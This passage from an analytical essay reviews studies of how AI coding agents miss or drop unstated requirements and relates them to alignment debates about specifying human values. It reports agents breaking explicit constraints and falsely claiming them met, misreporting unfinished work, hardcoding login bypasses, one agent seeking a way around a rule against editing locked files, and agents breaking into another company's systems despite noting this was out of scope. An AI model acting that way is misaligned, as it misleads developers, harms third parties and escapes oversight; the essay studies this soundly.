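The records also omit some of the information the agents used. Zhou and colleagues had a model check how much of a reference plan appeared in each record. Claude Code's records covered 79.7% of the points about where to make the change and OpenCode's only 43.8%, but the two solved almost the same share of tasks (32.8% and 33.0%). OpenCode must often have edited the right place without writing much about it. An agent could presumably also consider an unstated requirement without writing about it.

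The software around the model also affects how often it fails on requirements. Running the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex solved 40.5% of its runs and Claude Code 39.3%, but requirement failures made up 26.4% of the Codex runs and 40.5% of the Claude Code runs. The model's general knowledge was the same in both, so the frameworks led it either to look in different places or to record different things.

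### What agents learn by asking

If agents fail because they lack information, they should do better when they can ask for it. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs on Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent received an incomplete request and a starter project, and could put questions to a language model that played the client and knew all the requirements. Another model checked the client's replies for accuracy. The agent could ask as many questions as it liked before starting work, but then had to finish without further help.

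At that point, Li and colleagues split the run in two. One copy of the agent wrote the software, which had to pass every acceptance test. The other answered questions about what the client wanted, 512 across all the tasks. The copies were separate, so the coding copy could not pick up hints from the questions. This design measures what an agent knows without relying on what it writes down.

For two models, Li and colleagues also tried the extremes of no questions and complete requirements from the start.

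| Information available | GPT-5.6 Luna, tasks passed | GLM-5.3 Flash, tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request, no questions | 6% | 5% |
| Questions before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions closed 62.3% of the gap between the scores with no questions and with complete requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 51.5% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The very low scores without questions shouldn't count against the agents, because many of the missing requirements were the client's own decisions, such as which cancellations deserve a refund, and an agent couldn't work these out alone. It is more telling that the agents stopped asking so early. After Li and colleagues set aside unusually short and long conversations, the nine models they tested had obtained full information on only 33.6% to 53.7% of the hidden requirements by the end, although nothing prevented them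 from asking more.

The simulated client answered only what the agent asked. A real client might have mentioned refunds unprompted, so agents could learn more from people than they did here. But busy users often answer only what they are asked, too. An agent working with such a user discovers a requirement only if it thinks to raise the subject, which is hard to do for requirements it has not noticed.

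Agents did worse when they could keep asking questions while they coded. The pass rate was 26% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 13% for GLM-5.3 Flash, far below the rates when all questions came first, and their answers about the requirements were also less accurate. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents mixed up old assumptions with newer answers. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between getting information from users and using it, across 341 tasks on games, small applications and websites. Asking questions improved both the written requirements and the later code, but the models that questioned users most effectively did not always write the best requirements.

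Agents sometimes broke requirements they could describe correctly. In 6.1% to 7.8% of cases, depending on the model, the copy that answered questions described the required behaviour correctly, but the copy that wrote the software failed the tests for it. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that the program should raise an error for malformed historical data and return empty results for a valid but empty history. But its code first converted the input to a list, which turned an invalid empty dictionary into a valid empty list, so no error occurred.

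The agent had the information and apparently gained nothing from leaving out the error. This looks like an ordinary programming slip, so an agent that knows a requirement and still fails to meet it has not necessarily made a weighing failure. Slips probably also explain some of the tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna failed when it had complete requirements.

### Vulnerabilities in deployed applications

Applications already in use provide evidence that agents sometimes recognise a requirement and drop it. For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 open-source projects in which Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions, had made the first commit (a recorded change) and written at least 90% of the lines and commits. They drew 200 at random from the 984 web applications that were publicly reachable. AI auditors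 searched the code for vulnerabilities, and two of the researchers checked every candidate that survived an automatic test.

They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 182 of the 200 applications had at least one. The largest group, 28.6% of the total, was broken access control, which lets people see or do things they should not. The invoice endpoint that sends any customer's invoice to anyone belongs in this group.

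The researchers read the code, its history and its comments to explain how each vulnerability arose, and identified three classes of defect.

| Class | Share of vulnerabilities | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Memory defect | 13.5% | The agent adds a key check to new routes into the application and leaves 11 older ones open |
| Objective defect | 23.1% | The agent gets around a login error by adding a login route with a fixed user name and password |
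| Knowledge defect | 63.4% | The agent puts text from outside straight into a web page, so an attacker can insert a script |

The knowledge defects suggest that agents mostly fail to notice unstated requirements. However, Deng and colleagues worked from finished code, and unprotected code looks the same whether the agent overlooked a rule or decided to skip it. Most of this class (658 of 752 vulnerabilities) consists of violations of security rules that the request does not spell out but a safe implementation needs. When no comment explains such a violation, it is easy to classify as a knowledge defect. The class also includes users' mistakes. In one application, the agent exported copies of the database to files, apparently expecting the user to keep them private, and the user published them on GitHub. The 63.4% is therefore probably too high an estimate of how often agents did not notice.

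Objective defects leave better evidence, because the agent sometimes recorded its reasons. One application protected the tokens that give access to users' accounts only with base64 encoding, which anybody can reverse. The comment beside the encoding was "Base64, for demo", which suggests that the agent knew a real application would need more protection but left it out because it was building a demo. That would have been the right decision if the user had wanted a throwaway demo, but it became a weighing failure because the application went public.

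Memory defects are harder to classify. In one login page, a comment said that password verification should follow once the database had a password field, and that for now the page would just log people in. Nobody added the check, so anyone who entered a registered email address got into that user's account. Postponing it was defensible while nobody could reach the application, but the agent then lost track of the requirement without ever deciding against it. There were only 50 forgotten tasks, but Deng and colleagues rated 90% of them as critical or high in severity, compared with 66% of all the vulnerabilities.

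### Running the same tasks again

Deng and colleagues also tested whether current agents would repeat the mistakes. They selected 70 of the vulnerabilities, covering all three classes, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature. The standard set-up used GPT-5.6 Terra with a short prompt in the style of a non-expert, and seven variations each changed one thing. The researchers tested each vulnerability three times in each of the eight set-ups, for 1,680 runs in total. The table shows how often the flaw came back.

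| Change to the standard set-up | All flaws | Memory defects | Objective defects | Knowledge defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 19.6% | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| Prompt asks for code ready for production | 11.0% | 7.8% | 17.4% | 7.8% |
| Agent has a file of security instructions | 11.9% | 13.7% | 17.4% | 6.7% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 22.9% | 15.7% | 27.5% | 23.3% |
| Prompt asks the agent to review its changes | 23.8% | 17.6% | 31.9% | 21.1% |
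| Prompt gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% | 39.2% | 55.1% | 42.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% | 29.4% | 42.0% | 43.3% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% | 23.5% | 29.0% | 25.6% |

Asking for production-ready code more than halved the number of flaws, even though the prompt did not mention security. The agent must therefore have already known many of the rules. Asking it to review its changes made almost no difference. If the agent had only been hasty, the review should have helped more. Plausibly, the agent guessed from the short, casual prompt that a prototype would do and reviewed its work by the same standard, and mentioning production corrected that guess.

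On that reading, many of the flaws are partly specification failures and partly weighing failures. The agent may have known the rule but not known that this user needed it. The phrase about production informed the agent of the application's purpose and also gave more weight to everything that matters in production.

Detailed technical instructions made the results much worse. Deng and colleagues saw in the records that the agents followed such prompts more literally and relied less on their own judgement about security. A user who lists more requirements may therefore get code that meets fewer of the unlisted ones. The prompts also differed in style and content, so length alone may not be the cause.

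In 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw returned (20.7%), the agent explicitly acknowledged the risk but left the code insecure. These runs are the study's best candidates for weighing failures. Deng and colleagues write that agents "often" recognise risks and fail to act on them, which is rather strong for about a fifth of insecure runs, or 5.4% of all runs. But an agent can recognise a risk without writing it down, so the true share may be higher.

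A more serious gap is that the researchers did not count the runs in which an agent recognised the risk and then avoided the flaw. If there were 900 such runs, recognising the risk would nearly always lead to avoiding the flaw, but if there were ten, it would hardly make a difference.

The agents in those 90 runs often added a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of a fix. For an experienced developer, "add authentication before deployment" is enough. But many people who build applications this way are not developers, and may publish the application without understanding the warning. Whether this behaviour is a reasonable handover or a weighing failure can therefore depend on the user.

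### Breaking constraints that the user stated

Failing to meet a requirement is harder to excuse when the user has stated it. In the episodes that Tang and colleagues collected from real sessions, the most common complaint, found in 38.33% of episodes, was that the agent had violated an explicit constraint. The agent misread what the developer wanted in 26.95%, and an episode can belong to both groups. One developer asked for a minimal database change to let a single column hold empty values, and the agent expanded it into a full migration procedure.

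Missing information cannot explain most of these violations, unless the agent lost track of the constraint during a long conversation. The researchers attributed only 4.30% of all episodes to lost context. They labeled 73.68% of the violations as cases where the agent received the instruction and failed to follow it. They used this label when they found no more specific reason in the log, so it doesn't explain why the agent failed.

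In 4.91% of the violations, the agent followed its usual habits instead of what the developer had asked for. For example, a developer wanted a script with as little code as possible, and the agent added checks on data that another part of the program had already validated. These cases come closest to the agent weighing a developer's preference and rejecting it, because it put general good practice first, but the log may not show whether it considered the preference at all.

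The percentages are shares of complaints, and they can't be turned into violation rates because the logs do not show how many explicit constraints the agents obeyed. Developers also notice a broken rule they wrote more easily than a missing safeguard they never thought of, so counting complaints overstates the share of failures that involve explicit constraints.

From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell, but a growing share of them violated an explicit constraint. The share in which the agent misreported its own work, such as by claiming that a feature was finished when it did not run, also grew. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code more than obedience to constraints or honest reports. That fits what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts for qualities that a reward leaves out, although the AI models, tools and users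 all changed over the same months.

The two growing problems can reinforce each other. In 27.56% of the episodes with a misleading report, the agent had also violated a constraint and told the developer it was met, despite visible evidence that it wasn't. A developer can overrule an agent that openly drops a requirement, but if the agent claims to have met the requirement, the developer first has to discover that it didn't.

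Lim and Neo saw a clearer weighing failure when Kimi K3 acknowledged the rule against editing locked files and then looked for a way around it. The case is unambiguous, but it comes from only one session.

### The genie that knows what you meant

People who study AI risk were arguing about the difference between knowing and acting long before coding agents existed. One starting point is the 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky imagines an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that changes probabilities to bring about a chosen outcome. Its owner, who uses a wheelchair, sees his elderly mother trapped in a burning building and wishes for her to be far from its centre. The gas main explodes, and the blast throws her body out of the building.

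The owner wanted his mother alive and unharmed, but his wish specified only a distance. If he added "alive", the device might deliver her alive but terribly injured. He can press a button if he regrets the outcome, but if he dies before pressing it, the device treats him as satisfied. Yudkowsky concludes that no list of corrections is enough and that only a wish containing everything people care about would be safe. The invoice request also leaves out part of what the person wants, though the stakes are much lower.

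Rob Bensinger argued in 2013 that a superintelligence could understand people's wishes better than they do themselves and still not act on them, because its actions depend on its goals, and understanding human values does not make them its goals. This argument, that the genie knows but doesn't care, is the best-known reply to the objection that an intelligent machine would know what its owner meant. Programmers also cannot leave the problem to the finished system, because they have to build it before it can advise them.

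In 2023, Matthew Barnett argued that language models should change this assessment, because GPT-4 could already judge ordinary situations about as sensibly as most people, and anyone could read its judgements. In his account, earlier writers had considered it a major part of the difficulty to get such judgements in a form humans could use, and ordinary training had achieved much of this well before any superintelligence existed. He did not claim that those writers expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values, or that alignment was solved.

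Yudkowsky and others at MIRI answered that Barnett had misidentified the problem they thought was hard. They had always expected capable systems to learn what people value, and worried about getting the systems to pursue those values. In 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to his 2007 essay warning readers not to take it as a claim about what machines can understand. He maintains that the essay is about how much a system has to contain before it can safely grant a wish.

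Critics of the 2013 argument object that it assumes programmers write a system's goal by hand. Nobody does this for a language model, whose behaviour comes from training on human text and then on rewards. The argument may therefore show only that a system might understand people's values without acting on them, not that it will.

### Which side the coding results help

Both sides of this dispute usually assume that the system knows what people want. SWE-RPG and SWE-Clar show that today's agents often do not know what a particular project or client wants. A model can understand human values well in general and still not know which cancellations a particular firm refunds. This limits how much Barnett's observation helps a software developer, but it is not evidence that agents are indifferent to what they do know. SWE-Clar is somewhat encouraging for Barnett's view, since the agents could get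 some of the missing information through ordinary conversation.

The prompt about production supports Barnett more directly. In Yudkowsky's story, anything the wish leaves out can lead to disaster. Deng and colleagues' agents filled in many omissions themselves once they were given a short phrase about what the application was for. They drew on knowledge that would take pages to write out, so the user did not have to list the rules.

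Yet the result also illustrates Bensinger's distinction. GPT-5.6 Terra presumably knew the same rules when the prompt did not mention production, but the flaws appeared more than twice as often. The 90 runs in which an agent acknowledged the risk and left the insecure code in place are more direct evidence, because they don't require inferring what the model knew.

Tang and colleagues' sessions support Bensinger's side less than one might think from the 38.33% figure. They show that agents can receive an instruction and still not follow it, which is a reason not to expect a longer wish to solve everything. But the sessions don't establish that the agents had the instruction in mind and preferred something else.

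The vulnerabilities that Deng and colleagues attribute to missing knowledge don't support either side. If the agents overlooked the rules, they failed to apply general knowledge to a particular piece of code. Barnett's argument concerns judgements that a model makes when asked, while a coding agent has to notice by itself that there is something to judge.

### Carelessness without a rival goal

An agent can ignore what its user values without pursuing a different goal, just as a programmer who leaves a password in a public file usually isn't trying to help thieves. The phrase "doesn't care" can mislead because it suggests that the agent is competently pursuing something else.

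The agent that added a key check to new routes but left 11 older ones open seems to have considered only the code it was editing. If its aims had conflicted with security, it would have had little reason to write the check, though an agent that gave security full weight would have applied it everywhere. Deng and colleagues found 110 vulnerabilities in which the agent had failed to carry a protection from one part of the code to another. GPT-5.6 Luna's missing error for malformed data looks similar, since accepting the bad input served no visible purpose.

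Results also varied between identical runs. In 123 of the 560 combinations of flaw and set-up (22%), the agent reintroduced the flaw in some of the three attempts and avoided it in others. A firm preference against security would produce more consistent results. An agent that only sometimes thinks of the rule would vary in this way, but so would one that gives security about as much weight as competing goals.

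Objective defects come closer to suggesting a rival goal because they all favour an application that works now. But the user asked for a working application. The agent that added a fixed login to get past an error gave too much weight to that wish and too little to another. Training that rewards working code could produce this bias by making agents careless about requirements that aren't checked, without giving them any aim beyond the task.

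Researchers could test for a rival goal by making the secure solution as easy as the insecure one. An agent that was only cutting corners to finish should then choose the secure solution. If it kept choosing the insecure one, or undid a colleague's correction, carelessness would not fully explain its behavior. Deng and colleagues did not run this test, but their agents' response to a phrase about production suggests most would pass.

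Carelessness can still do harm. The Outcome Pump is dangerous because it pursues the one goal its owner enters, a distance, with enormous power and gives no weight to anything else. A careless coding agent with the ordinary power to edit files does the same damage as a careless employee with the same access, which can be considerable in a firm's billing system.

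## Whether the lesson carries over from requirements to values

AI safety researchers worry about systems with far more power than a coding agent, pursuing aims much broader than letting customers download invoices. The record of coding agents bears on that worry only if an argument with four premises holds up:

1. A request to a coding agent omits most of what the requester cares about.
2. Any objective that people set for an advanced AI system also omits most of what they care about.
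3. The omitted things are of the same kind in both cases.
4. The way today's agents fill the gap in a request shows how advanced systems will fill the gap in an objective.

This version is a reconstruction from claims that different authors make separately. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, come close to it. They worry that even a benevolent superintelligence could do serious harm if its goals do not exactly match people's, or if people cannot specify its objective precisely. They write that this "sounds like requirements problems", with the usual causes of ambiguity and incompleteness, and they believed that nobody had pointed this out before. They call for a major effort to work out what people wish and need from such a system. They do not claim that the behaviour of existing systems predicts what a superintelligence would do with an incomplete objective, and the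 evidence from coding agents depends on that claim.

### Requests and objectives both leave things out

The premise about requests is well supported. Most real requests only state the problem or the wanted feature, and the tasks in SWE-RPG lacked four or five necessary points each on average. It is harder to show that requests omit most requirements than that they omit many, because there is no agreed way to count requirements. "No other endpoint changes" could count as one requirement or, in a system with 200 endpoints, as 200. But the argument only needs the omissions to include things that would make the requester reject the work.

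Researchers disagree about whether users know which requirements they have left unstated. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) measures an agent's alignment with a task as the distance between the specification the user intends and the one the agent infers, which assumes the user already has a specification in mind. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) starts from a user who understands the task only in part. In its example, an agent carries out an instruction as written, and the user sees what it should have handled only after the software charges customers twice. On this view, the agent would have made the same mistake even if it had known exactly what the user had in mind. The user may learn the missing requirements from events, or the agent may work them out from the project.

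The premise about objectives also has support, but it is too strong as worded. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes an agent that learned to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners. It went round in circles and scored highly but never finished the race. For broader aims, Gabriel expects an agent to end up with a proxy that only partly matches what people want.

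*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) connects the problem of incomplete requirements to what the computer scientist John McCarthy called the qualification problem, the difficulty of stating every condition under which an intended outcome should hold. Even downloading an invoice works only if the disk is intact, the clock is right, nobody has renamed the folder, and so on without an obvious end. The paper argues that in open, changing systems nobody can generally certify that the written requirements are complete.

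Not every objective has this problem, though. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) attributes the alignment problem to the gap between what people want a system to achieve and the stand-in it learns from, and treats mathematics as an exception where the gap can vanish. If someone wants a proof of a precise formal statement, a program that checks every step tests for exactly that. In driving, a more typical case, a system that learns to imitate human drivers can improve its average score by predicting routine trips more accurately while responding less safely to rare hazards. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) also allows that a narrow task can have an explicit target, such as a list of approved actions. The premise therefore holds for broad objectives in open settings, which are the ones people worry about.

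Developers no longer write most objectives by hand. They ask people to rank a model's answers, train a second model to predict the rankings, and use its predictions as the reward. Things still get left out, though in a different way, because the reward can only reflect what the raters noticed in the answers they saw. Some developers instead train a model against written principles. Spizzirri (2026) objects in *The Specification Trap* that principles such as "be helpful" and "be harmless" can conflict and don't specify how to resolve the conflict, so the model has to learn a balance that nobody wrote down.

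### Six things an agent could align with

It is harder to judge whether unstated requirements and unstated values are the same kind of omission, partly because "what people want" can mean several things. Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets for an AI system. The billing project examples are invented.

| Target | The agent does | Example in the billing project | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
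| Instructions | What the user tells it to do | Builds a download that sends any invoice to anyone | Taking words literally can defeat their purpose |
| Expressed intentions | What the user means | Adds the ownership check that the developer took for granted | People can intend something misinformed or harmful |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behaviour shows they prefer | Writes no tests, because this developer always deletes them | People choose things that harm them, or want to control or hurt others |
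| Informed preferences | What the user would want if rational and informed | Writes tests, because the developer would want them after seeing how often downloads break | A rational, informed person can still have harmful aims |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the user | Suggests that an exhausted developer release the feature tomorrow | Something can benefit a person who has no right to it, such as stolen money |
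| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Refuses to hide a fee that customers never agreed to | Someone has to choose the principles, and people disagree about who |

Most of the coding evidence concerns the first two rows. Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 sessions but looked only at instructions and intentions. They took their version of the list from *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024). They also counted an episode only if the developer objected. Their data therefore can't include cases where an agent did what the developer meant but harmed someone else, or where it gave developers what they kept choosing even though it was bad for them.

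The security studies are a little more relevant to values, because a missing ownership check can harm people who gave the agent no instructions, such as customers whose invoices leak. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or also the preferences, goals and well-being of other people. That choice hardly matters for the invoice endpoint, because the firm and its customers both want the invoices kept private. It would matter if the firm asked the agent to record which customers open their bills late at night and sell the list to lenders. None of the coding studies described so far contains a conflict like that, so they can't show whose side an agent would take.

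The rows overlap somewhat, which helps the comparison. Gabriel points out that an agent may need a good grasp of people's values just to understand what they intend. His example is an instruction to do what is best for everyone, but the same applies to more modest requests. A coding agent told to "charge a reasonable fee for late payment" can't write the code without some idea of what is reasonable. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) therefore describes alignment with instructions and intentions as a possible stepping stone towards alignment with a society's values. It adds that research has tended to consider a single human operator, and that a whole society brings further problems, such as uncertainty about what is right.

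### How software qualities differ from values

Software has standard catalogues of what people want from it, such as the nine characteristics in ISO/IEC 25010. Values have catalogues too. Shen and colleagues compiled one for their review of more than 400 papers and found that research often overlooks values such as loyalty and environmental protection. But the entries in a catalogue can be too general to guide an agent. ISO/IEC 25010 lists security, for example, but that entry doesn't specify that a login page must take equally long to reject every kind of account.

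The more important difference is that engineers have agreed tests for many of the entries. They can attack the invoice endpoint and see whether the attack works, but they have no equivalent test for disloyalty. Even a narrow value can be hard to turn into a test. Großmann cites research on gender bias in a language model's word associations, in which researchers removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". They first had to judge which associations were harmful stereotypes, and other researchers have questioned judgements of this type.

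Software also has an owner who can decide what it should do. Lahiri (2026) writes in *Intent Formalization* that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct. This makes checking a specification slow, because somebody has to ask, but it also means that questions about it have answers. If the firm's owner says that former customers may download old invoices, that becomes the requirement. Nobody has the same authority to decide whether an AI system should put liberty before equality. Gabriel asks who has the right to make such decisions when people hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs, and he thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people can accept despite their differences.

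One reply is that software experts disagree too. When METR had maintainers review patches that projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. This shows that even experts who share a project's standards differ over what counts as good enough. It shows less about values, because many of the rejected patches were nearly acceptable and the projects had a working procedure for deciding, so merging a patch settled the matter for practical purposes. People who disagree about euthanasia usually hold views that are further apart, and they may not agree on who should decide.

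A better reply is that the owner's authority is narrower than it looks. The firm can decide that downloads should be slow, but it can't make it acceptable for strangers to read a customer's bills, because customers have their own claims, often backed by law. The most serious omissions in the coding studies, such as broken access control, involve requirements that were never the developer's alone to decide. The comparison with values is much closer for these requirements than for naming conventions.

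People want most software qualities as a means to something else. A firm wants fast downloads so that customers don't wait, and if customers never notice the difference, the reason for speed largely disappears. Events can therefore show that a requirement was mistaken. When software charges customers twice, people can tell that something was missing without a theory of ethics, so *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* can speak of "true requirements" apart from what the user believes. But people want honesty or fair treatment at least partly for its own sake. A lie that nobody discovers and that costs nobody money may still be wrong, and no error report will reveal it.

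The difference also affects how an agent should handle trade-offs. A developer may accept slightly slower code if it is shorter. Gabriel explains that many moral theories treat rights as limits on what anyone may do to a person, however much others would gain. He suspects that such limits may be difficult to guarantee in a system that learns by maximising a reward, since a reward encourages the system to trade a little of one thing for more of another. Some software requirements are also limits of this kind. For example, no number of extra features makes up for sending out the password file. But the quality scores and weighted rewards that researchers use for code mostly treat requirements as quantities, so they provide little practice with rights.

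Values also have to cover cases that their authors never imagined. In Spizzirri's example, developers train a system to be transparent, by which they mean explaining its reasoning clearly. The system then becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that do not describe how it reached its answer. "Transparency" now has two meanings, and the original training did not distinguish them. Software requirements change as well, but the new case usually falls under a familiar concern. When a firm begins to store scanned invoices as well as text, the team has to revise its memory limits, but "running out of memory" still means the same thing.

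### Contracts that nobody could complete

Software requirements and human values look more alike when one considers how people handle incomplete instructions in general. Lawyers and economists have long studied this in contracts. A firm that hires a builder to put up shelves writes down the number of shelves, the price and the date. It doesn't write that the builder must not block the fire exit, and it couldn't list every such rule. If the builder blocks the exit, the firm can still complain, and a court would probably agree. Law, custom and trade habits supply terms the contract left out, so contracts with gaps work well enough for most business.

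Gabriel follows Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield in applying this idea to AI. To understand what a person means, he writes, an AI system may need to understand the culture, institutions and practices that give people's words their implied meaning. On this account, nobody has to write a complete objective, but developers would have to build a system that can find the missing terms in the same sources people use.

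This is a strong argument that the two gaps have something in common. The ownership check, the builder's fire exit and a good deal of ordinary morality all come from the same shared expectations. An agent that protects customers' invoices without being told to has supplied an implied term, as a decent builder would. The competent stranger also relies on these expectations. Deng and colleagues' agents wrote safer code when the prompt mentioned production because they could infer from it which customary expectations applied.

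The comparison with contracts also shows what could go wrong. Courts both interpret contracts and enforce them. A builder who knows that fire exits must stay clear has a further reason to keep them clear, because the firm can sue. A language model may learn the interpretation from text, but nobody can sue it, and knowing an implied term does not guarantee that it will act on it. Parties to a contract also share an outside authority. Two companies from countries with different customs can name in the contract which country's law will apply, but people who disagree about what an AI system owes to animals or future generations have no equivalent authority to name.

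Customs also take time to form. Courts could often rule on early internet sales by comparing them with sales by post. Spizzirri describes an assistant that asks for consent before every important action, as its developers intended, but has become so close to its users that they agree to things they would otherwise have refused. A judge deciding whether that consent was real could look to the law on undue influence, which deals with people who exploit someone's trust. The comparison would be inexact, because the assistant won the trust as a by-product of training that favoured easy conversations. The contract model works best where people have already dealt with similar cases, and an advanced system may often face cases that are new.

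### What a practised trade can show

Even if unstated requirements and unstated values were the same kind of omission, coding could be a poor guide to how advanced systems will fill them in. Specialists have written about weaknesses such as path traversal for decades, and a model will often write the right defence once the weakness is named. Nobody has written a comparable literature on consent when people have come to trust an assistant. Good results on invoice endpoints could therefore make us too hopeful about how a system would act when it has no such literature to recall.

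The evidence could equally be too pessimistic. Many of the requirements that coding agents miss are private facts, such as which cancellations a client refunds, while much of what people want from an AI system is common knowledge. There is far more text about honesty than about any firm's storage module. Training on test results may also have given coding agents faults that a system trained mainly on people's judgements of its answers would not have, though that system could have other faults, such as a tendency to flatter. Nobody has measured whether this bias is larger than the one in the opposite direction.

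The coding evidence is more reassuring than it should be, because code is easier to check and to undo than most things people value. A test can rerun in seconds, and a repository keeps earlier versions of its files.

Tang and colleagues' figures fit this picture, since 90.50% of the episodes cost developers effort or trust but caused no irreversible damage. The percentage is rough, as the language model that rated severity agreed with human experts in only 64% of a sample. However, the logs show a resolution in 9.33% of the episodes, and 91.49% of those required the developer to object explicitly. So many of the successes depended on the developer to fill the gap. Gabriel expects that powerful systems may act too fast for anyone to direct them continuously, in which case they would have to fill such gaps correctly by default.

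A further problem is that a trained model can fill in what a request leaves out, while a training objective shapes the model in the first place. Studies of how agents handle sparse requests therefore apply most directly to sparse instructions that people give an advanced system after training. Evidence about the training objective itself has to come from experiments that change the reward, such as PreciseCoder, and there are far fewer of those.

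Some evidence about less supervised agents already exists. Großmann quotes METR's 2026 investigation of an attack in which agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote that the "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", but then said that the task was impossible, that other agents were doing it, and that they should continue. This resembles the weighing failures in the coding studies, where an agent noted a security risk and left the code as it was, but here the agents had more freedom and the victim was another company. The incident shows that the pattern can occur outside ordinary programming work, but a single case in an unusual setting can't show how often.

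*Alignment via Generalization* proposes treating alignment as generalisation, in which a system has to succeed across all the requirements that a proxy stands for. Researchers could test the transfer more directly by rewarding a model for meeting varied unstated requirements in code and then giving it other work, such as the phone tasks in *Implicit Intelligence*. If the model also became better at protecting files and settings that its users had not mentioned, that would support the step from code to wider concerns. Improvement only in code would suggest that the lesson was specific to programming. Comparing the model with a copy that received the same amount of ordinary training would help rule out a general gain in ability as the explanation.

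### Three problems in specifying a target

Großmann divides the difficulty of specifying what an AI system should align with into three problems, and the coding evidence reaches them unequally:

- The normative problem is to decide what the target should be.
- The epistemic problem is to find out what people in fact want and what consequences an action will have.
- The dynamic problem is that the target can change over time.

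The coding studies are mostly about the epistemic problem. SWE-Clar and SWE-RPG both show agents failing to find out something that has a definite answer. An AI system that manages a hospital's appointments or a city's traffic would face the same task on a larger scale, and the coding results suggest that it would too often make assumptions instead of asking questions. Asking questions before starting may help, since it made the coding agents do much better.

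Großmann also gives a reason for caution with such evidence. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and people easily reconstruct one afterwards. If researchers decide what somebody intended only after seeing the result, they can call almost any harm unintended. He imagines an AI system that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. By the standards of that time, it might have acted just as people wanted. If transformers later did great harm to society, someone judging only by results would call the system misaligned. Großmann prefers the approach of negligence law, which judges an action by what the person could have known at the time.

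The coding benchmarks differ in how well they meet this standard. Any competent programmer could have foreseen DualGauge's attacks, but DevIntent's rule about reversing digits was impossible to guess. Some of the failure rates therefore probably include misses that nobody would blame a human contractor for.

The coding evidence covers only part of the dynamic problem. Developers often change direction once they see what the agent has produced, so the agent's target can change within an hour. Großmann is more concerned with slower changes in what a society accepts, and with a possibility he calls performative target shift, in which an AI system influences the preferences by which people will later judge it. Something similar could happen in a repository, where later agents and new employees copy the patterns in agent-written code. A team might come to accept long functions because most of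 its code now has them. None of the studies followed a team long enough to see whether this happens.

The normative problem lies almost entirely outside the coding evidence, because in every benchmark a client, a maintainer or the person who wrote the tests had already chosen what the agent should satisfy. Großmann mentions a proposal to align AI with principles that come from a fair process, and answers that this moves the problem to deciding what makes a process fair. A firm seldom faces that question over its invoices, because its staff already accept who decides.

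Gabriel's distinction between minimalist and maximalist alignment narrows this conclusion a little. Minimalist alignment ties a system to some plausible account of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, while maximalist alignment follows the best account of values for a whole society or the world. Coding agents can provide evidence about the minimalist aim even if the normative problem is unsolved, because people of almost any moral view would object to deleting the only copy of the passwords or publishing other people's bills. An agent that often fails to avoid such outcomes is a warning. Success would be less informative, because an agent can avoid them and still have nothing useful to offer when reasonable people disagree about values.

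### When a specification stops changing

Spizzirri argues that the three problems belong together and that better engineering of current methods will not remove them. He combines three philosophical ideas. The first is Hume's observation that facts alone do not settle what ought to be. A person who ranks one answer above another may be expressing a deep commitment, a passing mood or a misunderstanding, and the data look the same in each case. The second is Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy cannot be weighed on a common scale. The third, which Spizzirri calls the extended frame problem, is that a capable system changes the world in which people defined its values, as in the example of transparency.

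He claims that known solutions to each difficulty run into the others. Collecting more data about people's choices does not help if those choices reflect conflicting values. Keeping several objectives instead of one allows for the conflict, but the system still has to act, and data cannot determine which objective should take priority. Whatever balance the developers choose will go out of date as the system changes its surroundings. He calls this the specification trap, and thinks it takes hold when a specification is no longer revised in response to the activity it governs. In his view, periodic retraining weakens the trap but does not remove it, because the system still pursues a fixed target between updates. He does not claim to have proved that no fixed specification could work, and considers it an open question whether anyone can build the alternative, a system that keeps revising its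 values by taking part in human moral life.

The first two difficulties mostly do not arise with requests to coding agents, but the reason does not apply to human values. A firm's owner can make something a requirement by deciding that it is one, so there is little gap between what someone wants and what ought to happen. The owner can also settle a conflict between speed and simple code by picking one. Anyone who thinks the evidence on coding agents shows that values can be learned in the same way has to explain what would take the owner's place.

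When a person is present during coding, the specification also stays open in practice. The developer sees the endless scrolling, says they wanted separate pages, and the target changes. Spizzirri would not count this as a real escape, because the correction is lost when the conversation ends and the model's training stays the same. That hardly matters to a developer who only wants separate pages, but it does matter when the same model makes the same mistake in thousands of conversations.

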